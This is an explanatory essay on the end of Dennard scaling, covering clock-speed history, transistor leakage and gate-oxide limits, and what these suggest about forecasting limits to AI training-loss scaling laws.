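# The end of Dennard scaling and whether understanding a mechanism can show where a trend will stop

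## Clock speeds, Dennard's scaling rules and loss curves

A processor's clock speed, or clock frequency, is the number of times per second that the electrical signal timing its work ticks. Clock speeds climbed steeply from the early 1970s to the early 2000s, then nearly stopped rising around 2005. Engineers call the cause the end of Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM, whose team set out rules in 1974 for making transistors smaller and faster without making the chip run hotter. Those rules came from the physics of the transistor, so the episode is a test of whether people who understand what drives a trend can tell where it will end. AI forecasters face a similar problem with training loss, the error a language model makes in predicting text, which has fallen as companies have built larger models.

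The early numbers come from Intel's *Microprocessor Quick Reference Guide*. The 8080 of 1974 ran at 2 MHz, or two million cycles a second. The 386 started at 16 MHz in 1985, the first Pentium reached 66 MHz in 1993, and the Pentium III reached 1 GHz (1,000 MHz) in 2000. The fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 GHz and belonged to a range that Intel dates to 2004. From the 8080 to the Pentium 4, clock speed rose 1,900-fold in thirty years, or about 29% a year. Sources disagree about the 4004 of 1971, the first single-chip microprocessor. Intel lists 108 kHz, while Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues give a speed of up to 740 kHz in *CPU DB*, a Stanford database of 790 processors.

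Twenty years later, in March 2024, Intel (2024) announced what was then the fastest desktop processor, with a top speed of 6.2 GHz. That is 1.6 times the Pentium 4's speed, a gain of about 2.5% a year. At the old pace, it would have been close to 600 GHz. AMD's desktop chips have stayed at or below 5.7 GHz since 2022, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Zen 6 "Olympic Ridge" CPUs Could Clear 6 GHz*, and in December 2026 an AMD chip above 6 GHz was still a rumour.

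The year of the break depends on the machines examined. Kogge (2011), in *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design*, a lecture course at the University of Notre Dame, puts it in 2004. The software-engineering blog Shape of Code dates it to 2007, and Danowitz and colleagues, who pool chips from many manufacturers, find that frequencies stagnated from about 2000.

Other measures of progress kept rising. The Pentium 4 of 2004 had 125 million transistors. A server processor that AMD launched in July 2026 has 203 billion, about 1,600 times as many, and runs at just over 5 GHz, according to *AMD EPYC Venice CPUs Stomp NVIDIA's Vera With 20% Faster Single-Core* (Mujtaba, 2026). The transistors went into more cores, up to 256, each a processor in its own right. Single cores also improved, but more slowly than before. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) reports that mainstream chips became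 28 times faster on standard tests between 1996 and 2004, and then 4.6 times faster over the next eight years, though the author drew the trend line by eye. Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) plots 9,161 later test results, which were still trending upward by 2024.

Chips kept improving after 2005, and only their clock speeds stalled, mainly because of power. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains that higher clock frequencies demand more power, and that processors had reached a power level at which further increases made little economic sense.

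### How a transistor switches and what it costs

A processor contains millions or billions of MOSFETs, transistors that act as switches with no moving parts. Each one controls whether current flows between two regions of silicon, the source and the drain. A third terminal, the gate, sits above the channel between them, with a thin insulating layer underneath it. A voltage on the gate creates an electric field that reaches through the insulator into the silicon and opens a path for electrons from source to drain. The path closes when the voltage is removed.

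A transistor's threshold voltage is the gate voltage at which it turns on. The supply voltage is the voltage at which the chip's circuits run, and the gate receives this voltage when a circuit switches the transistor fully on. The further the supply voltage is above the threshold, the more current the transistor carries and the faster it can switch the next one.

Switching costs energy because each transistor has to fill and empty the gates and wires it drives, which hold charge like tiny buckets. Engineers measure the size of the bucket as capacitance, *C*. Charging it to a supply voltage *V* takes an amount of energy equal to *CV*² from the power supply. Half of that turns into heat on the way in, and the other half sits in the bucket until the circuit empties it, when it turns into heat as well. One full cycle therefore costs *CV*², and a circuit that goes through *f* cycles a second uses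 power

*P* = *C* × *V*² × *f*

Most circuits do not switch at every tick of the clock, so engineers multiply by an activity factor, but this does not affect the argument. Because power depends on the square of the voltage, halving the voltage cuts the power to a quarter, while doubling the frequency only doubles it. A designer who can keep lowering the voltage therefore has a lot of room to raise the frequency.

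A chip's heat has to leave through its surface, so the limit on a design is usually its power density, the heat given off per unit of area, rather than its total heat.

### Dennard's rules

In 1974 a typical commercial transistor had a channel about 5 micrometres long. Shortening the channel alone did not work well, because the drain began to interfere with the region that the gate should control, and the threshold voltage dropped. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) proposed dividing the voltages and every dimension, including the thickness of the insulator, by a factor κ (kappa), and multiplying the doping by κ. Doping is the concentration of impurity atoms that gives the silicon its electrical character. An electric field is a voltage divided by a distance, so the field inside the small transistor is the same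 as in the large one, and electrons travel a shorter path at the same speed.

The team tested this with κ = 5. They built transistors with insulators 100 and 20 nanometres thick and compared the currents. When they redrew the small device's curves with both scales reduced by five, the two sets looked much alike, and the threshold voltage had also fallen by a factor of five. They attributed the exact match in current partly to luck, and found that electrons moved about 10% less easily through the more heavily doped silicon.

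In practice the industry took smaller steps. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives a typical κ of 1.4 per generation, which multiplies dimensions and voltages by about 0.7.

| Quantity | Change under Dennard's rules | One generation (κ ≈ 1.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width, insulator thickness | 1/κ | × 0.7 |
| Supply and threshold voltage | 1/κ | × 0.7 |
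| Doping concentration | κ | × 1.4 |
| Electric field | 1 | unchanged |
| Current | 1/κ | × 0.7 |
| Capacitance | 1/κ | × 0.7 |
| Switching delay | 1/κ | × 0.7 |
| Clock frequency | κ | × 1.4 |
| Area per circuit | 1/κ² | × 0.5 |
| Energy per switching event | 1/κ³ | × 0.35 |
| Power per circuit | 1/κ² | × 0.5 |
| Power density | 1 | unchanged |

The lower rows follow from the upper ones. In one generation, length and width each shrink to 0.7 of their old values, so the area falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, or about half. Capacitance is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness, so it falls to 0.49 / 0.7 = 0.7. The charge a transistor has to move is capacitance times voltage, which falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The current is 0.7 of its old value, so moving that charge takes 0.49 / 0.7 = 0.7 of the old time, and the clock can run 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as fast.

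These changes multiply capacitance by 0.7, voltage squared by 0.49 and frequency by 1.43, so power, the product of the three, falls to 0.49 of its previous value. Each circuit uses about half the power and takes up half the area, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same. The manufacturer can fit twice as many circuits on a chip of the same size, each running 1.4 times as fast, with no extra cooling.

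Power density stays constant under these rules only if the voltage falls. Kogge works through the same generation with the voltage held fixed. If the clock still speeds up by 1.4, the changes in capacitance and frequency cancel, and each circuit uses as much power as before. Because the circuit takes up half the area, power density doubles, and it doubles again with a second such generation. Chip designers faced this problem in the early 2000s, when supply voltages almost stopped falling because lower threshold voltages let too much current leak through transistors that should have been off.

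### Training loss

AI forecasters watch pretraining loss, which has its own scaling rules, though their origin differs from that of Dennard's. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half, 2.3 if it was one tenth, and zero if it was one. Pretraining loss, also reported as log-perplexity, is the average of these losses over a large body of text that the model was not trained on. An average loss of 2 is about what a model would get if it always divided its probability equally among seven tokens, including the correct one.

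Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record the loss of each, and look for a formula that fits. A widely used one, a neural scaling law, is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The other five symbols are constants that the researchers choose to match their data. *A* sets how much loss comes from the model being too small, and *a* sets how quickly that part shrinks as the model grows. *B* and *b* do the same for having too little text. *E* is the irreducible loss, which no model could remove because text is partly unpredictable.

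Suppose *a* is 0.3. Then each tenfold increase in parameters halves the size term. It does not change the text term, which is why developers enlarge the model and the training text together. The computing needed for training grows roughly with *N* times *D*, so the same formula can express loss as a function of compute. The formula also implies a limit, since *L* can never go below *E*. But *E* is fitted along with the other constants, by extrapolating from models whose loss is still well above it, and estimates of it vary.

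### Fitted laws and mechanisms

Dennard's table and the loss formula both give exponents for turning one quantity into another, but the table comes from a mechanistic theory and the formula is a phenomenological law. A phenomenological law is a regularity fitted to observations without an account of what produces it. "Clock speeds rise by 29% a year" is another example. Nothing in the loss formula explains why *a* should be 0.3 and not 0.5, or whether the value will hold for a model a thousand times larger than any in the data. A mechanistic theory describes the parts and processes that produce a regularity, and therefore the conditions under which it holds. Dennard's team derived the gain in speed from the gate, the insulator and the field. Their derivation requires every voltage to fall along with the dimensions, so readers can investigate whether the voltages will fall, whereas the growth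 rate alone gives them no such condition to check.

The line between the two is a little blurry in practice, because a mechanistic theory can have the right parts and still predict the wrong numbers. Dennard's rules treat the mobility of electrons as constant, which his team's own measurements showed to be slightly wrong. In the semiconductor industry's later planning data, Kogge finds that gate delay falls with feature size to the power 1.37, whereas the rules give exactly 1.

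### Laws about machines and trends over years

A second confusion, between two kinds of curve, does more damage to forecasts. Some curves relate one engineering quantity to another, such as a transistor's speed to its size or a model's loss to its compute. Others plot a quantity, such as clock speed or loss, by year. People easily confuse the two because they move together for long stretches. But a calendar trend also depends on somebody changing the input at a steady pace, and it includes the effects of every other improvement made along the way.

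Clock speeds rose much faster than Dennard's rules alone would have produced. Under those rules, each generation makes transistors 1.4 times as fast, and up to the early 2000s a generation took two to three years, which gives 12% to 18% a year. Actual clock speeds rose by about a third every year between the 386 and the Pentium 4. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues put the gain at about a doubling per generation in their 2005 paper, *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*. The extra speed came largely from designers dividing each instruction into more and shorter steps, so that less had to happen in each clock cycle. The number of steps grew from two in the 386 to more than thirty in the late Pentium 4. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that processors around 2012 would have run at only about 500 MHz if designers had relied on faster transistors alone.

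Clock speeds then stopped following their upward trend over time, but the law about transistor speed still held. Danowitz and colleagues find that transistors kept getting faster with each generation. Because short steps waste energy, designers used the extra speed to do more work in each step rather than to raise the clock speed further.

Earlier, clock speeds had kept rising even though manufacturers ignored half of Dennard's rules. Through four generations of chips, from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, they kept the supply voltage at 5 volts so that new chips would work with existing systems. The chips produced more heat as a result. Between the 386 and 2005, power density grew more than 32-fold, whereas following the rules would have kept it flat. From the 386 to the Pentium 4, feature size shrank 16-fold, voltage fell about fourfold and frequency rose 200-fold. Danowitz and colleagues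 calculate from the power formula that these changes should have raised power density 200-fold. Circuit techniques such as switching off the clock in idle parts of the chip kept the increase smaller.

Loss by year can diverge from the formula in the same two ways. If companies stopped buying more computing power, loss by year would flatten even if the formula held perfectly. If researchers found better training methods or better text, loss by year could keep falling after the constants fitted to older models were out of date. A bend in the yearly chart is therefore weak evidence that the formula has failed, and next year's loss is hard to predict even when the formula fits well. Anyone who forecasts that loss will stop falling has to specify whether they mean the yearly curve or the formula's curve.

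Dennard and his colleagues understood the mechanism about thirty years before clock speeds stopped rising. Did knowing it let people predict that there was a limit, how small a transistor would be at that limit, or what year clock speeds would stop rising?

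## Leakage below the threshold voltage, the limit Dennard stated in 1974

Dennard's team knew in 1974 that subthreshold leakage would not follow their scaling rules. When a transistor's gate voltage drops below the threshold, some current still leaks from source to drain. This leakage grows about tenfold each time designers lower the threshold by a tenth of a volt, and the scaling rules require them to lower it with every generation.

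### Why a transistor leaks when it is off

Electrons in the source must get over an energy barrier in the channel to reach the drain, and the gate voltage controls the barrier's height. At the threshold voltage, the barrier is low enough for a substantial current to flow. At zero gate voltage, the barrier is much higher, and raising a transistor's threshold raises its barrier in the off state.

Heat gives the electrons a range of energies, and a few have much more than most. Taur (2002), in *CMOS design near the limit of scaling*, explains that some electrons in this high-energy tail cross the barrier to the drain even when the transistor is off.

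The share of electrons with enough energy to cross a barrier of height *E* falls exponentially as *E* rises. It is proportional to exp(−*E*/*kT*), where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Dividing *kT* by the electron's charge, *q*, gives the thermal voltage, which is about 26 millivolts at room temperature. Raising the barrier by 26 millivolts cuts the number of electrons that cross by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7. Cutting it by a factor of ten requires raising the barrier by 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) times as much, or about 60 millivolts.

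The gate voltage has to change by a little more than that. The insulator and the silicon below it share the gate voltage between them, so only a fraction of any change, 1/*m*, reaches the barrier. Taur gives *m* as

*m* = 1 + 3 × (thickness of the insulator) / (depth of the depletion layer)

The depletion layer is the zone of silicon under the gate that the electric field has cleared of mobile charge. Since the insulator must have some thickness, *m* is always more than 1. The change in gate voltage that changes the leakage tenfold is then

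*S* = *m* × 2.3 × *kT*/*q*

and the leakage current of a transistor with its gate at zero is

*I* = *I*₀ × exp(−*qV*ₜ/*mkT*) = *I*₀ × 10^(−*V*ₜ/*S*)

where *V*ₜ is the threshold voltage and *I*₀ is the current at the threshold. At room temperature *S* cannot fall below 60 millivolts. Taur considers 1.3 a reasonable upper limit for *m*, which gives about 80 millivolts. But chips run hot, and at 100 °C, Taur's worst case, the same transistor needs nearly 100.

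Dennard's rules do not reduce *S*. They shrink the insulator and the depletion layer by the same factor, so *m* stays the same. *k* and *q* are constants of nature, and *T* depends on the cooling. The threshold voltage shrinks, however, so each generation has fewer steps of *S* between the threshold and zero.

Suppose *S* is 100 millivolts and the threshold is 0.5 volts. The current falls tenfold five times as the gate voltage drops from the threshold to zero, so the transistor leaks 1/100,000 of its threshold current when it is off. With a threshold of 0.2 volts, the current falls tenfold only twice, and the transistor leaks 1/100 of its threshold current. Lowering the threshold by 0.3 volts therefore multiplies the leakage by a thousand.

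The same arithmetic explains why designers could ignore the problem for so long. The commercial transistor that Dennard's team started from had a threshold of about 2 volts and carried about a ten-millionth of an amp at that voltage. After twenty tenfold drops in current, its subthreshold leakage would be one electron every five years, far less than its other small leaks. The team's rules, applied with κ = 5, lowered the threshold to 0.4 volts, which raised the leakage to about 60 million electrons a second. That is still only a hundred-billionth of an amp.

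These tiny currents add up across a processor. Its logic gates use CMOS, which pairs two complementary kinds of transistor so that one of each pair is off whenever the gate is at rest. In principle a resting gate uses no power, but current leaks through all the transistors that aren't switching, and Taur notes that only around 1% of a processor's transistors switch at any instant.

Taur considers a chip with 100 million transistors and estimates that each can leak no more than a few tens of billionths of an amp on average, which requires a threshold voltage of at least about 0.2 volts. If each transistor leaks 30 billionths of an amp, the chip leaks 3 amps, or 3 watts at a supply of 1 volt. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 volts would raise the leakage power to 30 watts, at a time when high-end processors used 50 to 100 watts for useful switching.

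### From a fixed threshold to a stalled clock

If designers lower the supply voltage without lowering the threshold, transistors switch more slowly, because the current a transistor carries when it is on depends on how far the supply is above the threshold. With a supply of 1 volt and a threshold of 0.2, the difference is 0.8 volts. Halving the supply reduces the difference to 0.3 volts. The transistor then has half as much charge to move, but the current falls by more than half. Switching takes 1.3 times as long if current is proportional to the difference, and 3.6 times as long if it is proportional to the square of the difference, as it was in the transistors of 1974. For this reason, Taur puts the minimum supply voltage for fast chips at about 1 volt.

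Once the supply voltage stops falling, power density doubles with each generation if the clock keeps speeding up by a factor of 1.4. Even with the clock unchanged, it rises by 40%, because the capacitance per square millimetre rises by that much. A manufacturer whose chips already run as hot as it can allow has to reduce power use just to keep the same clock speed, for example by leaving more of the chip idle at any moment.

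The supply voltage had been falling quickly before this. Horowitz and colleagues find that from the mid-1990s it followed a rule of 10 volts per micrometre of feature size, so a chip with 0.25-micrometre features ran at about 2.5 volts. The rule held until the 130-nanometre generation, though in high-performance processors it had begun to fail one generation earlier, at 180 nanometres. At 32 nanometres, the rule would have given a supply of 0.32 volts, barely above the thresholds of the time, but someone who extended it without considering the threshold would have had no reason to expect it to stop.

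### What the physicists wrote before the limit arrived

The first published minimum was for the supply voltage, and it came two years before the scaling rules. In *Ion-implanted complementary MOS transistors in low-voltage circuits*, Swanson and Meindl (1972) derived equations for a transistor near the point where it turns on, and used them to work out how a CMOS inverter, the simplest logic gate, responds to its input. They found that these circuits needed a supply voltage of at least about 8*kT*/*q*, or 0.2 volts at room temperature. A logic gate has to turn a slightly degraded input back into a clear one or zero, and it can do that only if the supply voltage is large enough to make a transistor's on-current much larger than its off-current. The voltage needed for this also scales with the thermal voltage, *kT*/*q*.

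Specialists knew the result well, and the article that reported it was among the ten most cited in its journal's history, according to the IEEE Solid-State Circuits Society Newsletter's *A JSSC classic paper* (2003). But the number was too high, and later theory lowered it to 2(ln 2)*kT*/*q*, or about 36 millivolts. *Supply-Voltage Scaling Close to the Fundamental Limit Under Process Variations* describes two chains of 1,000 inverters that worked at 50 and 60 millivolts.

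Fast processors never came near either figure, since their supply voltage stopped falling at about 1 volt. The National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics*, from the late 1990s, explains the gap. It puts the minimum supply voltage for CMOS at 50 to 100 millivolts. Dropping straight to that level from the 3 volts then in use would cut switching energy a thousandfold, but designers would have to lower the threshold voltage roughly in proportion to maintain speed, and leakage would become unacceptable. The appendix weighs switching energy against leakage for a wide range of circuits and concludes that about 1 volt is a good general choice.

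That was close to where the voltage settled, but according to the appendix, the tightest limits on performance would come from the wires between transistors rather than from leakage. Wire delays grow relative to transistor delays as everything shrinks. The appendix's analysis of leakage was sound, but working out which of several known limits would matter first was a separate, harder problem.

Dennard and colleagues had addressed leakage in their 1974 paper, directly after reporting the measurements that confirmed their scaling rules. They found that the slope of the current below threshold was the same for the scaled-down transistor as for the original. Engineers who wanted to work at room temperature or above would have to accept that "the subthreshold behavior does not scale as desired". The team considered dividing the absolute temperature by κ as well. With their κ of 5, that would have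 meant running the chip at about 60 kelvin, or −213 °C. They objected that electrons move much more easily in cold silicon, which would have upset the scaling rule for current.

Dennard and his co-authors were worried about leakage in dynamic memory, which stores each bit as a small charge behind a transistor that is off. Even a leak too weak to matter in a logic circuit can drain that charge and lose the bit. They did not connect leakage with processor speeds or give a date when it would become serious.

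Partly because of leakage, Dennard's team made an exception to scaling every voltage in the same paper that introduced the idea. Strict scaling gave them a transistor with a 0.4-volt threshold and a 3-volt supply. Their improved design used a 0.9-volt threshold and a 4-volt supply, with a thicker insulator that was easier to make. They valued the higher threshold because the transistor would still turn off fully under the worst conditions. They also tested a version whose threshold was easier to control, but preferred not to use it for memory because its current fell too slowly below the threshold.

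By 1995 the problem had reached logic chips. In *CMOS Scaling for High Performance and Low Power*, Davari, Dennard and Shahidi (1995) set out guidelines for the next ten years of transistor design, ending with channels shorter than 0.1 micrometres and a 1-volt supply. They warned that lowering the threshold voltage along with the supply voltage would bring a "substantial rise in standby power", and that designers would have to give up some performance or change their methods. They expected the problem to remain manageable until about 2004.

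Despite its warning about the threshold, the paper was optimistic about speed. It projected transistors about seven times as fast as the 5-volt devices then in use, a gain of roughly 21% a year over the next decade. It described two ways to reach 1 volt. The slower one stayed close to the original scaling rules and saved a great deal of power, while the faster one quadrupled power density.

### The optimum threshold voltage

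Eleven years later Dennard returned to the subject with two IBM colleagues in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006). They used their own records to plot the electric field in fast transistors against channel length. The field had risen steadily as channels got shorter, because voltage had fallen only as the square root of length. Under the 1974 rules, halving the length should have halved the voltage, but the voltage fell by only about 30%. Their record goes back further than the one Horowitz and colleagues used, and part of the rise dates from the years when the industry kept the supply at 5 volts.

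They believe that designers settled on this slower decline to keep performance rising smoothly without the surge in leakage that a faster cut in the threshold would have caused. If they are right, leakage was slowing the fall in voltage long before the fall stopped. The slower decline also meant more heat per unit of chip area. In their version of the rules, power density rises with the square of the electric field, so a voltage that falls as the square root of length raises power density by about 40% per generation.

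At the 90-nanometre generation, gates were 50 to 70 nanometres long, the supply voltage was 1 to 1.2 volts, and leakage made up a significant part of the total power in hot chips with low threshold voltages. Dennard, Cai and Kumar concluded that the threshold voltage had reached its optimum for that supply voltage. If designers lowered both voltages again in the next generation, the chip would use more power at a given speed than if they left both unchanged.

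Lowering a chip's supply voltage can raise its total power. A hypothetical chip with a 1-volt supply and a 0.2-volt threshold uses 77 watts for switching and leaks 23 watts. Cutting the supply to 0.9 volts reduces the switching power by 19%, to 62 watts. If the designer also has to lower the threshold by 40 millivolts to keep the same speed, and *S* is 100 millivolts, the leakage current rises 2.5-fold. At the lower supply voltage, this raises the leakage power from 23 to 52 watts, so the chip uses 114 watts instead of 100. With a threshold of 0.5 volts, it would have leaked a thousandth as much to begin with, and the same changes would have saved power.

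Horowitz and colleagues had reached the same conclusion a year earlier by treating the two voltages as variables to optimize. For each supply voltage, they calculated the threshold voltage that minimizes energy in a 90-nanometre inverter at 80 °C. The last column of the table shows the extra energy needed to gain a little more speed by raising the supply voltage, relative to the first row.

| Supply voltage | Best threshold voltage | Energy cost of extra speed |
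|---|---|---|
| 0.55 V | 0.321 V | 1 |
| 0.70 V | 0.189 V | 6 |
| 0.85 V | 0.183 V | 25 |
| 1.00 V | 0.182 V | 61 |

The best threshold voltage hardly changes for supply voltages between 0.7 and 1 volt. Below that range it rises, so a designer should raise the threshold and accept a slower chip, which is the opposite of what the 1974 rules prescribe. Dennard, Cai and Kumar make the same point. At the best setting, leakage power is about 30% of switching power. The high leakage of chips in the mid-2000s was therefore largely deliberate, since a higher threshold would have required a higher supply voltage and more power overall.

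Dennard, Cai and Kumar then worked out what would happen if transistors kept shrinking and speeding up at a constant voltage. Power density would quadruple in two generations. So would the density of current in the wires, which can wear them out by dragging metal atoms along. The threshold voltage would also have to rise slightly to keep the balance, because shorter channels and thinner insulators increase leakage at a given threshold.

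They saw several ways to cope with this. Manufacturers could cool chips with liquid flowing through tiny grooves in the back of the silicon, give up some peak speed, or lower the supply voltage modestly and use the gains from shrinking to add more processors. They calculated that between the 65- and 32-nanometre generations, a chip could hold four times as many processors, each about 32% faster, at the same total power. Clock speeds had recently been doubling in a single generation, so a 32% gain over two was a drastic slowdown. The industry took roughly this path, adding cores while clock speeds rose slowly.

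The calculation assumed that engineers could make transistors much more alike. In 2006, leakage varied tenfold between chips from the same process, which corresponds to a spread of about 100 millivolts in the threshold voltage. Designers had to allow for both the leakiest and the slowest chips. Dennard, Cai and Kumar estimated that doing so doubled the energy per operation at a given speed. Better manufacturing could reduce that penalty, since physics did not set it.

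### From a limit to a date

Physicists could derive from the thermal voltage alone that cutting leakage tenfold at room temperature takes at least 60 millivolts of extra threshold voltage, however small the transistor. Setting a minimum threshold also requires deciding how much leakage to tolerate. Taur's minimum of 0.2 volts is based on a particular number of transistors and a particular leakage allowance for each. The minimum is not very sensitive to this allowance, which helps forecasters. Accepting ten times as much leakage lowers it by only another 0.1 volts.

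The year is harder to predict. Suppose two engineers disagree tenfold about tolerable leakage, so that one would stop lowering the threshold at 0.3 volts and the other at 0.2. If thresholds fall by 30% per generation, as under the 1974 rules, the second engineer stops about one generation later. If they fall with the square root of length, it takes more than two generations. At two to three years per generation, the engineers' stopping dates differ by two to seven years. The forecast also depends on how quickly the industry shrinks its transistors. Davari and colleagues assumed that manufacturers would keep to their three-year cycle, which they could not have confirmed from the physics of leakage.

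The optimum also depends on what a chip is for. Horowitz and colleagues consider a processor that works in bursts, active only 1% of the time. Because it leaks even when idle, its leakage should be 100 times lower than that of a processor that is always busy. That raises the best threshold by about 160 millivolts, unless the designer can cut off the power to idle circuits. A phone chip can therefore reach the limit well before a server chip that uses the same transistors.

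Horowitz and colleagues find that total energy changes by less than 10% as leakage goes from 20% to 100% of switching power. Within that range, companies could stop lowering the threshold voltage a little earlier or later with almost no effect on total energy, so the exact timing depends on habit and planning as much as on physics.

Temperature is the only term in the thermal voltage that engineers can change. Dennard, Cai and Kumar reported that test circuits redesigned to run at −50 °C used about 2.5 times less energy per switching event than standard ones at 100 °C, with no loss of speed. If manufacturers lowered the temperature along with the dimensions, they could again scale the threshold voltage as in 1974. Dennard's first team had rejected cooling because it made electrons move more easily, but in 2006 he and his colleagues counted this as one of its benefits. Some mainframes had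 used cooled chips, but the technique had never become widespread, and a refrigeration system adds complexity and uses power. The limit of about 1 volt applies to fast chips that have to work without refrigeration.

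## Forecasts of the thinnest oxide and the smallest transistor

Physicists in the 1990s correctly expected the supply voltage of fast chips to settle at about 1 volt. They and their predecessors were less accurate in forecasting how small a transistor could become and how thin the insulating layer under its gate could be. Manufacturers passed most of the predicted limits, in one case within five years of the forecast's publication.

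### The smallest workable transistor

Wallmark and Marcus (1962), in *Minimum Size and Maximum Packing Density of Nonredundant Semiconductor Devices*, calculated that the smallest practical device was a cube about 10 micrometres on a side. They considered the limited resolution of manufacturing tools, the overheating of closely packed devices, and cosmic rays, which disturb the charge in a device or knock its atoms out of place. They also considered the random placement of impurity atoms in silicon, which makes small devices differ even when they are made in the same way. The number of impurity atoms is typically off by 0.1% in a region meant to hold a million, but by 10% in one meant to hold 100.

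The figure applied to a computer with 100,000 components that ran for a month between failures and had no spare parts to replace broken ones. Wallmark and Marcus thought the limit was close, since the working regions of many existing devices were only two to five times larger. They suggested using redundancy and negative feedback to keep improving computers after that. The limit soon reached hobbyists through Electronics World, whose *Microelectronics* (1963) gave it as 10¹³ nonredundant devices per cubic foot, which works out to one device in every 14-micrometre cube.

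By 1974 a typical commercial transistor had a channel only 5 micrometres long. In January 2006 Intel made a memory chip with more than a billion transistors, 10,000 times as many components as Wallmark and Marcus had assumed. According to *The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007), six of the chip's transistors fitted into little more than a third of a square micrometre, so each took up about 0.06 square micrometres. One face of the 1962 cube has an area of 100 square micrometres.

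The effects that Wallmark and Marcus described are real, and random differences between transistors were still a problem for designers in 2006. But the limit set by the resolution of manufacturing tools reflected the tools of 1962. Keyes (1992), in *The Future of Solid-State Electronics*, shows the smallest printable feature halving every five years. The heat limit depended on the type of circuit, and Keyes credits CMOS with greatly relieving it.

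In 1972 Hoeneisen and Carver Mead looked for a limit inside the transistor, in the depletion layers that separate regions at different voltages. As Keyes explains, the thickness *w* of such a layer follows from the voltage *V* across it and the concentration *N* of impurity atoms:

*w*² = 2*εV*/(*Ne*)

Here *e* is the electron's charge and *ε* is the permittivity of silicon, which describes how it responds to an electric field. A smaller transistor needs thinner layers, and at a fixed voltage only heavier doping can make them thinner. At 1 volt, silicon with 10¹⁶ impurity atoms per cubic centimetre has a layer about 360 nanometres thick. With 100 times the doping, the layer is 36 nanometres thick and the field inside it is ten times as strong. Eventually the layer can't withstand the voltage, because electrons tunnel through it or the field accelerates them so much that they knock other electrons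 loose and start an avalanche.

This limit depends on the voltage, because the minimum thickness of a layer that can survive is proportional to it. Twenty years later, Keyes called the limit "very durable" but did not consider it fundamental, since it also depends on the material. Silicon carbide withstands much stronger fields than silicon, so it would allow much thinner layers. The simple formula also assumes uniform doping, and Keyes pointed out that designers could get around such estimates with more complicated patterns of impurities.

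The National Academies appendix on low-power electronics, from the late 1990s, estimated how short the channel could get with these workarounds. It put the minimum length at about 100 nanometres for a transistor with uniform doping and an insulator 3 nanometres thick. Concentrating the impurities below the surface would reduce that to 50 nanometres. A transistor with gates on both sides of the channel, which nobody yet knew how to manufacture, could reach 25, and so could an ordinary one with a better insulator that nobody had yet demonstrated. The appendix concluded that transistors could keep shrinking for more than 20 years if engineers remained as inventive as they had been.

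### Why thin oxides leak

Until 2007 the insulator under the gate of a processor's transistors, called the gate oxide, was silicon dioxide. It had to become thinner as channels became shorter, or the gate would lose control of the channel. In their 1998 paper *MOS Scaling*, Thompson, Packan and Bohr reported that for two decades the channels in Intel's chips had been about 45 times as long as the oxide was thick.

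Subthreshold leakage consists of electrons with enough heat energy to get over an energy barrier. The gate oxide, an insulator, is also an energy barrier, but electrons can tunnel through it without that energy. An electron behaves partly as a wave, which fades away inside the insulator instead of stopping at its surface. If the layer is thin enough, some of the wave reaches the other side, and the electron has a small chance of appearing there.

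The wave's height falls by a factor of *e* over a distance λ, which depends on the height of the barrier and therefore on the material. The chance of finding the electron is proportional to the square of the wave's height, so for an oxide of thickness *t*

leakage ∝ exp(−2*t*/λ)

Physicists at Bell Laboratories estimated in 1999 that a good barrier had to be at least 6λ thick, or 0.7 nanometres, which makes λ about 0.12 nanometres. At that value, leakage grows tenfold each time the oxide loses 0.14 nanometres, about half the width of a silicon atom. They measured a similar rate. An oxide nominally 1.8 nanometres thick leaked a hundred-thousandth of an amp per square centimetre, and one nominally 1.0 nanometre thick leaked 10 amps, a million times as much. Some of the increase came from roughness, which brought the two surfaces of the thinner oxide very close together in places.

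Forecasters agreed on this mechanism but not on how much leakage was too much.

| Forecast | Thinnest usable silicon dioxide | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| National Academies, late 1990s | 3.0 nm, possibly 1.5–2.0 nm | Almost no tunnelling, or little compared with a circuit's average current |
| Thompson and colleagues, 1998 | 1.6 nm | Tunnelling equals subthreshold leakage |
| Bell Laboratories, 1999 | 0.7 nm if perfectly smooth, 1.2 nm in practice | The layer still works as a barrier |

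*The Relentless March of the MOSFET Gate Oxide Thickness to Zero* (2000) suggested that tunnelling might rule out silicon dioxide layers thinner than 1.3 nanometres.

Thompson and colleagues derived their limit from the amount of leakage they would allow. They assumed that tunnelling could add as much leakage as transistors already had when they were off, which was about a billionth of an amp per micrometre of width. For a gate 0.1 micrometres long, that is 1 amp per square centimetre, the leakage through an oxide about 1.6 nanometres thick at 1 volt. From the usual ratio of oxide thickness to gate length, they concluded that gates could not be shorter than 0.1 micrometres and that the industry would reach that length in 2002.

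Intel began production with a 1.2-nanometre oxide in 2003, according to a 2007 account by Mark Bohr and colleagues. Gates in that generation were 50 to 70 nanometres long. Bohr had also written the 1998 forecast with two others, and he later helped to break the limit it set.

The leakage allowance had changed because subthreshold leakage, according to Bohr and colleagues, grew about threefold with each generation, and three generations separate the chips of 1998 from those of 2003. If tunnelling leakage could still equal subthreshold leakage, the allowance had grown 27-fold. Tunnelling leakage grows tenfold for every 0.14 nanometres removed from the oxide, so the larger allowance permits an oxide 0.2 nanometres thinner, or 1.4 nanometres thick. Intel made its oxide thinner still, which produced more heat. Tunnelling leakage in its processors grew about 100-fold between 2001 and 2003.

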